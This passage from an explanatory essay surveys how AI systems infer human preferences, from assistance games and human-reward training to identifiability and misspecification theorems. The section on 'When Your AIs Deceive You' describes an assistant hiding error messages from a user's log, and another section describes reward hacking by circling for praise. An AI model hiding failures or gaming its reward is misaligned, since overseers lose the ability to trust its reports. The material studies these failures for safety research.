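Now suppose the worker presses 22 out of habit, because a previous occupant of the desk always did. They would have pressed it whichever temperature they preferred, so the presses are not evidence of their preference, and the system should keep its probability that they prefer 22 at 0.5. But the system still multiplies the odds by 2.7 with each press. After ten presses that probability is above 99.99%, and more presses will raise it further.

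A system that allowed for habit would do better. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that the worker always presses the same button, which is equally likely to be either one regardless of what they want. Its belief that the worker prefers 22 degrees then develops differently:

| Presses of 22 in a row | If the system assumes noisy choice | If it also allows for habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
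| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 63% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 52% |

The last figure falls because someone who was really choosing would press the less-favoured button about a quarter of the time. Ten identical presses therefore suggest habit, and a habit of this kind carries no information about temperature. But the system could reach this conclusion only because its designer had described the habit correctly in advance. In general, a system cannot separate what people want from the errors they make by observing their behaviour alone.

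### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the system watches a person go about their usual activities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two faults in this approach. First, a robot should not simply adopt the reward it infers. If people's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot should aim for them to have coffee, not to have some itself. Second, people who act as if nobody is watching make poor teachers. Making coffee efficiently does not show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

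Their alternative, the game between a person and a robot described earlier, is now called an *assistance game*. At the start, chance determines the state of the world and a quantity θ (theta), which describes what the person wants. The robot cannot see θ, but both players know how likely each value was. In every round, both observe the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. Because they share a score, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although the rules contain nothing about teaching or learning.

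In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that saw two paperclips would infer a strong liking for them and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each, the robot could infer that they cared about both almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.04 on their own two items but gain 3.2 on the robot's. A robot that assumed it was watching someone work alone would misunderstand a person who was trying to teach it.

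Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to cancel a meeting. It estimates a 60% chance that the user would welcome this, a gain of 10 points, and a 40% chance that they would mind, a loss of 10. Cancelling without asking yields 2 points on average. If the assistant asks first, it gains 10 points when the user agrees and loses nothing when they refuse, for an average of 6. Asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption takes away less than 4 points. The same reasoning applies to letting a person switch the system off. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, made this uncertainty the basis of a wider proposal for AI in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

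The argument depends on how sure the assistant is and how often the user makes mistakes. In the example, even if asking has no downside, deferring is better only if the user gives the wrong answer less than 40% of the time. If the assistant were 99% sure that the user wanted the meeting cancelled, it would defer only to a user who was wrong less than 1% of the time. An overconfident assistant, like the heating system that mistook habit for preference, therefore loses its reason to defer when correction is most needed.

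The game also assumes that there is only one person, that they know what they want, that it never changes, and that it is among the possibilities the robot considers. The best pair of policies depends on the two players being able to agree beforehand on how to communicate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a real system would have to manage without this. The robot must also have the person's reward as its aim, which training may not achieve.

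Until recently, such games were also too hard to solve unless they were very small. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier versions had about ten possible goals or fewer, while their own Minecraft assistant had to consider about 10^400 possible buildings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. If both the person and the assistant follow these methods, in the long run they earn on average at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share in every such game unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt. People may not follow the prescribed methods, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

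### Praise as a verdict on the last action

An assistance game needs an accurate account of how people behave towards a learner. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people train a program by rewarding and punishing it as it acts.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a method called TAMER. A trainer watches the program and presses a button to approve or disapprove. The program learns to predict the trainer's response to each action in each situation, then takes the action it predicts will get the most immediate approval. It does not add up the approval it expects later, which Knox and Stone argue is unnecessary because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when judging it. TAMER also ignores silence, since the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped because they are satisfied.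 Untrained members of the public taught it two tasks, and it needed fewer attempts than programs learning on their own.

Knox and Stone found, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that adding up approval can have absurd results. People praise more than they punish. In two of Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total. Suppose a program learning to walk to a door has received some praise for steps along the way. If it can walk in a circle and collect half a point per step, its total will grow without limit as long as it never reaches the door, which would end the task. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. Discounting later rewards does not necessarily solve it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the circle is still worth 50 points, which may be more than anyone gives for reaching the door.

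To test this, the researchers used a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one of them. They built a reward model from the feedback of each of 19 people who had already trained cars to do it, then trained new cars to maximise the total reward. When later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, the cars failed to reach the top in the 400 steps allowed with all 19 models, which is the worst possible score. Yet with every model, they collected more predicted approval than cars trained to maximise only immediate approval. The five that the researchers watched were all going round in circuits. This is reward hacking without lying or tampering, since the program is only maximising its total approval. The 19 people had given their feedback to cars that maximised only immediate approval, so they might have responded differently to these.

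### Why praise fades

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given situation deserves the same response whenever it happens. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50, for a mild electric shock, and 50, for praise and treats.

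The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In its first two attempts, some people saw it walk straight across the green squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and others saw it take the best route. On the third attempt, everyone saw it take the roundabout route. The first step of that attempt earned praise from people who had seen the dog do badly (+9.8 on average), but blame from those who had seen it take the same route before (−18.3) and those who had seen it do well (−10.8).

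MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's usual behaviour

Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the roundabout route 6 and the best route 10. The roundabout route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −4 for one that usually takes the best route. Once a dog always takes the best route, the advantage of taking it is zero. Praise therefore fades as the learner improves, even though the trainer still values the behaviour just as much. This could help explain why Cobot's average reward fell even as it learned to please its most dedicated trainers.

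The experiment only partly fits this formula. A dog that repeated the roundabout route should have received about zero, but people punished it. They may have expected the dog to improve with training. That would fit the account by Jeon and colleagues, in which people reward and punish a robot by comparing what it did with what they expected.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, a learning method that treats each response from the trainer as an advantage (how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour), and compared it with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. One of the researchers first gave the robot running TAMER many rewards in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to move towards a cylinder. When shown both objects together, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it moved off, because TAMER had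 treated the smaller reward as a lower rating for staying still. Under COACH, any reward makes the behaviour more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours the researcher tried to teach, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that combined simpler skills.

### Comparisons and regret

In RLHF people compare two results, so they don't have to decide how much praise to give. But the system still needs a correct assumption about what they are comparing. When the results are clips of a robot, the usual assumption is that people prefer the one with the higher total reward during the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that makes this doubtful. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher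 total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best decisions available. If luck plays no part, the formula is:

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

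Suppose a van loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual assumption gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. But the first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With these regrets, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

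To see which account describes people better, the researchers taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The regret formula assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choice people made, and the usual formula about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The regret formula fits better, but both leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. With plenty of comparisons, systems based on either formula learned to drive the van almost perfectly, but with fewer comparisons, the regret version succeeded more often.

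The usual formula also has a flaw that no amount of data can correct. If a reward of −1 per step became +1 per step, the totals of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount, and the formula would predict exactly the same comparisons. But a van that loses a point per step hurries to its destination, whereas one that gains a point per step never arrives. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policy, if people follow the regret formula and the system gets enough examples of every possible comparison. People also have to recognise good decisions, which becomes less likely as a system's abilities exceed theirs.

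If people do judge by regret, it is surprising that RLHF works as well as it does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A system that makes the usual assumption then learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and treats this as a reward. The best action in any situation scores zero and everything else scores less, so the system gains nothing by going round in circles. The mistake becomes harmful when the estimates are slightly wrong. If the system gives a circular path a score of 0.1, for example, it can again earn an unlimited total by never finishing.

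The same paper reinterprets how chatbots are trained. Developers usually train a model to get the highest score for each answer, as though the conversation ended there. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer also affects what happens later. But if people already consider the later effects when they compare two answers, choosing the highest-scoring answer at each turn is the right policy.

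Another approach is to change how people judge, so that their answers fit the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) develops training and question formats to do this. The approach may suit a few dozen contractors, but it would be hard to apply to a whole population and impossible to apply to signals that people give off without noticing.

### Learning from what users say next

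Most people who use a chatbot never rate it, but their next message often shows what they thought of its answer. To see how common this is, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 real conversations by hand (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). More than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a demand for missing detail, and praise was rare. The people who trained Knox and Stone's programs mostly gave praise, so a feedback model that works for people who agreed to act as trainers could be badly wrong about people who are just trying to get something done.

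The praise was also a doubtful guide to how the chatbot should behave. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the chatbot for agreeing to requests it should have refused. A system that took this praise as evidence of what the user wanted would infer that correctly, but it would also learn to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues then gave a stronger model the original answer and the user's complaint, had it write a better answer, and trained another model on these answers. The training helped with short test questions but not with longer, more realistic ones. Part of the difficulty may be that the stronger model was given a bad answer along with the complaint. When it was given neither and wrote an answer from scratch, an automatic judge chose that answer slightly more often than the revised one, even when the judge was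 given the complaint.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) got better results by having a model reassess its own words.

1. The model answers a message, and the user replies.
2. The same model receives the original message again, together with the user's reply, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer.
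3. Training makes the words whose probability rose more likely in future, and those whose probability fell less likely.

For example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no, but the model answers yes and adds an explanation. The user complains. Given that complaint, the model assigns the explanation a lower probability, so training discourages it. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would have barely moved and the model would have learned almost nothing.

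The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to a rival model's, and also improved at following instructions, writing and coding. With conversations picked at random, the gains were smaller and it became slightly worse at coding. The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted to the change.

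Under idealised assumptions, the change in probability equals the user's hidden reward for the answer, apart from a correction term, so the method can count as a form of value learning. Its feedback model is the language model's understanding of what people mean when they reply. This can handle far more kinds of reaction than a formula with two options, but its assumptions are harder to check because nobody has written them down. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

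*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that combining a user's long-term history with what they say in the current conversation produces answers that suit individual users better. Its experiments used a fixed set of past conversations. According to the paper, the gains should be larger if the model keeps learning while people use it, which is closer to the continuous feedback Silver and Sutton have in mind.

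Less evidence supports the use of signals that people do not put into words. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that recommends films and other products and is rewarded partly for how engaged users seem and how their mood changes. Its recommendations improved, but the feedback was simulated. Anyone who simulates users must decide in advance how a satisfied user behaves, so the experiment cannot show whether real users' engagement and moods indicate what they want.

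## Why the same feedback fits many different preferences

A false assumption about habit, like the heating system's, is only one reason feedback can mislead a system. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, a mistake can look just like a preference, and the system's model of how people choose or what they can see can be wrong. More feedback of the same kind solves none of these problems. Feedback from new situations can help identify the right reward, but only if the system already has a correct model of how the person's preferences lead to their behaviour.

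### Several rewards behind one behaviour

Suppose a woman always takes the best route to work, which goes through a park. If every reward in her life doubled, she would still take it, so her behaviour does not reveal the scale of her rewards. *Potential shaping* is a less obvious change that also leaves her behaviour as it was. It assigns a number Φ (phi) to every place and adjusts the reward for each move:

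new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(place she enters) − Φ(place she leaves)

If the discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.9 per step, and Φ is 5 for the park and 0 everywhere else, the adjustment adds 4.5 points when she enters the park and subtracts 5 when she leaves. If she leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces that loss to 4.5, and the two cancel. The adjustment never changes which route is best, so someone watching her cannot tell whether her rewards include it.

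Luck creates a similar ambiguity. If someone's behaviour shows that a game with even odds is worth 5 points to them on average, they might get 10 points from winning and none from losing, or −10 from winning and 20 from losing. But if the odds changed so that players won 90% of the time, the game would be worth 9 points to the person who likes winning and −7 to the one who likes losing.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for several kinds of feedback, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person. By their test, the ambiguity matters only if rewards that fit the feedback would lead to different results in the intended use.

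| Unlimited feedback | What the system still cannot tell | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of someone who always acts optimally, in every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best | Yes |
| Behaviour of someone whose errors are rarer when they cost more | Shaping, and how the reward divides between lucky and unlucky outcomes | Yes |
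| Comparisons of clips of every length, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula | Nothing about events that can happen | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, without errors | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments little more than their order is clear | Not always |

People who make errors are more informative than people who don't, because how often they err indicates how much better they think one option is. If someone picks one option over another 73% of the time, the formula implies a gap of one point. If they always pick it, the system learns only that it is better. Suppose a man always ranks a sunny holiday above staying at home, and staying at home above a rainy holiday. Without knowing the size of the gaps, a system cannot tell whether to book his trip when the chance of rain is 50%. Errors provide this extra information only if they follow the formula exactly, which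 real errors are unlikely to do.

So the ambiguity is often harmless if the system acts in the environment where it learned. But Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can become almost unlimited if the system moves to an environment where actions have different chances of leading to each outcome. The game with changed odds is a small example.

We can reduce this ambiguity by combining kinds of feedback that leave different things uncertain, or by observing people in several environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a way to measure the benefit. Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards, and the smaller the volume of rewards still possible, the less ambiguity is left.

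*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that estimates both an answer's average score and how much that score varies. Comparisons between answers cannot determine both. Two answers with average scores of 2 and 1 and a spread of 1 predict the same choices as two with average scores of 4 and 2 and a spread of 2. The paper proves that the ambiguity disappears if the system also learns how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent".

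### Wants and errors

All of this assumes that the system knows how the person turns wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a system could learn without that knowledge.

1. A person's behaviour depends on their reward and on their *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits.
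2. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so that further observation would add nothing.
3. For any reward at all, there is some planner that would turn it into exactly this behaviour.
4. Choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward does not pick out the right one.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about the person that do not come from watching them.

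If Ann eats cake whenever someone offers it, at least four explanations fit her behavior, and each would lead a helpful system to do something different.

| Why Ann eats the cake | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| She wants cake and is good at getting what she wants | Bring her cake |
| She wants to avoid cake, but always does the worst thing for her own aims | Keep cake away from her |
| She wants nothing and has a fixed habit of eating cake | Nothing in particular |
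| She likes cake but cares more about her health, and gives in when cake is in front of her | Help her avoid being offered it |

Watching Ann in more situations doesn't show whether she likes cake. If she crosses town to reach a bakery, she could still hate cake and have a perfectly perverse planner, which makes her act against her preferences. Asking her doesn't help either, as long as the system treats her answer as one more piece of behaviour. If she hated cake and wanted people to know it, a perverse planner would make her say that she likes it.

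The perverse explanation may seem absurdly complicated, and scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ann's behaviour is a million bits long. Applying a correct planner to its reward also reproduces her behaviour, so a program that describes them both can't be much shorter.

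The explanation in which Ann has habits and no wants consists of the same program plus a reward of zero, so it is barely longer than the program alone. Another short explanation combines a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of one point for whatever she actually does and nothing for anything else. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost no length, and produces an explanation in which she always takes the lowest immediate reward.

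A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person would have to separate the influence of taste on each price from the influence of the irrelevant number. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

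The argument about opposites is stronger. Adding two minus signs to any realistic explanation produces another of about the same length in which the person wants the reverse, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from what they most want to avoid. This holds for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a strange one in which the right answer is very short. Including a program's running time in the measure of simplicity does not solve this problem.

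One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity seems to work well even though physicists could also invent short but silly ways to divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions. Even if simplicity does work there, a physicist loses little by choosing the wrong one of two theories that agree about every possible observation, while a system that makes the same kind of mistake about Ann may take away something she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that shows how large the loss can be. For any choice an observer makes without knowing the reward, there is some reward under which that choice falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

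### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Even a weak assumption can rule out a lot. For instance, if Ann does better than chance at getting what she wants, she cannot always be choosing what she wants least.

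*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a system that learns from several experts without knowing which to trust, and that can reverse the answers of an expert who seems to be misleading it. With enough overlapping comparisons, the system can determine the reward up to a constant and a single choice of sign. Either the experts it trusts are honest, or they are all misleading it and the true reward is the reverse. Knowing that one particular expert is honest would be enough to determine the sign, but the comparisons cannot show whether that expert is honest.

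Another source is research on how people go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews methods that allow for people's tendency to overvalue the near future or to avoid risk. If Ann avoids walking past the bakery, a system designed to account for her short-sightedness could infer that she cares about her health. But a psychologist who calls a choice an error has already assumed something about what the person wants. People also disagree about which choices are errors. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, some people changed their minds about what was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

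Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, but she stays in. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his manner, that he will. She acts the same way in both cases, though she wants opposite outcomes. A system could look for evidence inside the person as well as in her actions.

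If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code and see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. They would still need to know that a variable labelled "cards" stood for the cards. The same difficulty applies to the kind of brain implants Musk wants AI systems to learn from. Recordings of Alice's brain activity might show how she reached her decision, but only if researchers knew which activity represented the cards, Bob, and her hopes for the evening.

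In practice, language models may supply many of the missing assumptions, because they learn from a vast amount of writing in which people explain one another's wants, excuses and mistakes. Given a description of Ann, a model will probably infer that she likes cake and perhaps wishes she ate less of it, and is unlikely to classify her as perfectly perverse. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model does not infer her wants from behaviour alone. It also relies on the assumption that what people write about wants is broadly true.

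That seems a reasonable assumption, and the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues already depends on something like it. But it brings people's disagreements into the system. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and a model trained on the writing of both would have to favour one or compromise between them. Common sense about cake may also be a poor guide to choices that nobody has written about.

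### A model of the person that is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small error in the model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that the damage depends heavily on which model is used. A system that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee of learning the right reward if that assumption is wrong in any way. A system that assumes people make random errors is safer, because it can still find the best policy as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, whatever pattern their errors follow.

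Ann does not meet that condition if she cares more about her health than about cake, because her most likely action whenever someone offers her cake is the wrong one. The model therefore works for people who are careless but not for people who reliably make the same mistake.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the system is wrong about how much the person discounts the future. This is a serious weakness, because researchers' estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the resulting errors as a distance between two rewards, from 0 if they rank all policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in opposite order. They proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they regard as very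 large. The same is true if the system is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

For example, suppose the system assumes that the woman who walks through the park has a discount factor of 0.90, when hers is really 0.91. By the system's calculations, adding any shaping term to her reward makes no difference, even one where Φ is 100,000 for the park. That term adds 90,000 points when she enters the park and subtracts 100,000 when she leaves one step later. At the assumed discount factor, the loss shrinks to 90,000 and cancels the gain. At her real discount factor, it shrinks only to 91,000, so each visit leaves her 1,000 points worse off. The system could therefore settle on a reward that explains her daily walk at the assumed discount factor but favors staying out of the park at her real one.

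A sensible learning method would probably not choose such an extravagant reward. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting which rewards a system considers could avoid some of these failures, but the limits must not exclude the true reward.

They also prove that very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour, so even a small error in observing someone can matter. For example, someone who likes tea very slightly better than coffee might choose tea 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite taste 49.9%. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the scale used to measure error ignores how strongly people care. Confusing these two drinkers counts as the largest possible error, though neither would mind much.

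Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a worst case in which a tiny error in the model leads to a huge error in the reward, but they had to construct it by giving the imaginary person a bias at exactly the actions that the system happened to observe. Under milder conditions, they proved a limit on the error:

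average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the average mismatch between the person's choices and the predicted ones, in situations the person actually meets. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model also halves the limit on the error in the reward.

The result requires people to respond to rewards in a fairly regular way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this condition, but the condition held for many of the biases they tried.

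The idea was tested first with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and then with ten real people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as its model came closer to how the players behaved, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate.

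Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite order. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The spacecraft experiment also had only one unknown number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the system had little room for error. The two sets of results are compatible. Better models of people probably lead to better estimates of what they want, but nobody can yet guarantee this for a system that has to learn about everything a person values.

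The kind of error a system assumes people make also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. A system that assumes the person's errors are random concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

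The way people choose also changes as they gain experience, but most methods assume it stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a reward from someone who is still learning what to do, without assuming that they already choose well apart from random errors.

### Judging what one cannot see

Even a person who knows exactly what they want can give misleading feedback if they don't know what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The user reads only a log of the results, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it. If the log doesn't mention the software, the user cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

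Suppose the installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 10 points to the user, a reported failure −10, and a hidden failure −12 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is blank, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the installation, so a blank log seems to them to be worth −1.2 on average.

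| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors, because the user's comparisons favour whatever looks best. With these numbers, RLHF would stop teaching this only if the user were more than 83% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for behaviour that makes results look better than they are. Training favours this behaviour whether or not the assistant intends to deceive.

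Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the assistant can produce a long report that the user would rather not read. If the user tends to assume that an empty log means the assistant did nothing, training favours the long report. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

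They prove that these are, in a certain sense, the only two ways to fail. Suppose what happens fully determines what the person sees, RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the person. Then the policy RLHF chooses must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best policy.

Giving the system a correct account of what the user can see helps, but it is not always enough. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, their comparisons reveal only the average value they place on them. An average of 10 fits a user who values both at 10, but it also fits one who values a success without error-hiding at 0 and a success with it at 20. A system that attributed the second set of values to the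 user would hide errors. Unlimited comparisons would not correct it, because both users would give the same answers.

In the long-report example, the feedback contains enough information to recover what the user wants. Lang and colleagues also prove that in cases like this, a small mistake about the user's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. In four simulated cases across the two examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for what the user could see found it in three, one of them partly by luck.

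In real use, the system would have to know what each person would believe on seeing each possible result, and these beliefs may differ between people. Lang and colleagues suggest combining easy judgements of what is visible with a smaller number of full inspections, which take more work, or letting people question the system about what it did. Questions help only if people can get truthful answers. The problem would be much larger for an AGI that learned from a whole population, because most people would see very little of what it did, and their smiles and heart rates would respond to what they believed had happened.

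People also overlook things they can see. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot could wrongly infer that they don't mind where the cup goes. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot work out which features the person's teaching left unclear, ask them to compare options that differ in those features, and explain what to look at. In simulations with few questions, choosing questions this way beat a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the targeted questions and the explanations both helped the robot infer what people wanted, and each made the other more effective.

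## What smiles, heart rates, clicks and ratings measure

Even if a system had an exact model of what makes people smile, click and give ratings, it would still have to determine which of these signals reflect what matters to them. Suppose Tom opens a video app at nine at night, planning to watch for half an hour. He laughs a lot and keeps letting the next video start. At one in the morning the app asks him to rate his evening, and he gives it five stars. The next day he is exhausted, makes mistakes at work, and wishes he had gone to bed at ten.

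### Five things a signal might measure

| | What it is | Tom's evening |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | How a person feels at a particular time | Amused at ten, bored and restless by half past twelve |
| Reported satisfaction | The judgement they give when someone asks | Five stars |
| Preference shown in choice | What they pick over the alternatives | One more video, about 200 times |
| Preference held on reflection | What they would rank higher after thinking it over with the relevant facts | Half an hour of videos, then bed |
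| Welfare | How well their life goes for them | Depends on what makes a life go well |

A person's reported satisfaction can differ from the sum of their momentary feelings. In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and rate the whole procedure afterwards. The overall ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. If Tom judges his evenings similarly, one very funny video at the end could make up for two dull hours.

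Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists think it is the balance of pleasure over suffering, so they would weigh Tom's laughter against his tiredness the next day. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and many count only what a person would want if well informed. Objective list theorists think some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. All three could agree that Tom should have gone to bed at ten. But a hedonist would want a system to track his mood, a desire theorist would want it to ask for his considered opinion, and an objective list theorist might be more interested in how much he slept.

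### Reading feelings from faces

Hibbard's machines would take their reward from expressions of happiness, which assumes that a machine can tell how people feel from their expressions. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence that faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, their review, sets out four conditions for reading an emotion from a face, such as anger from a scowl. People must scowl whenever they are angry (reliability) and rarely at other times (specificity). The pattern must also hold across situations and groups of people (generalizability), and researchers need independent grounds for thinking that the person is angry (validity).

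The evidence mostly falls short of these conditions. Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. At other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp, and they also scowl when concentrating.

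Suppose Tom is angry 5% of the time. He scowls in a quarter of his angry moments and in 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 moments, he will scowl about 12 times when he is angry and 48 times when he isn't. If a camera system labels every scowl as anger, about four in five of those labels will be wrong, and it will miss three-quarters of his angry moments.

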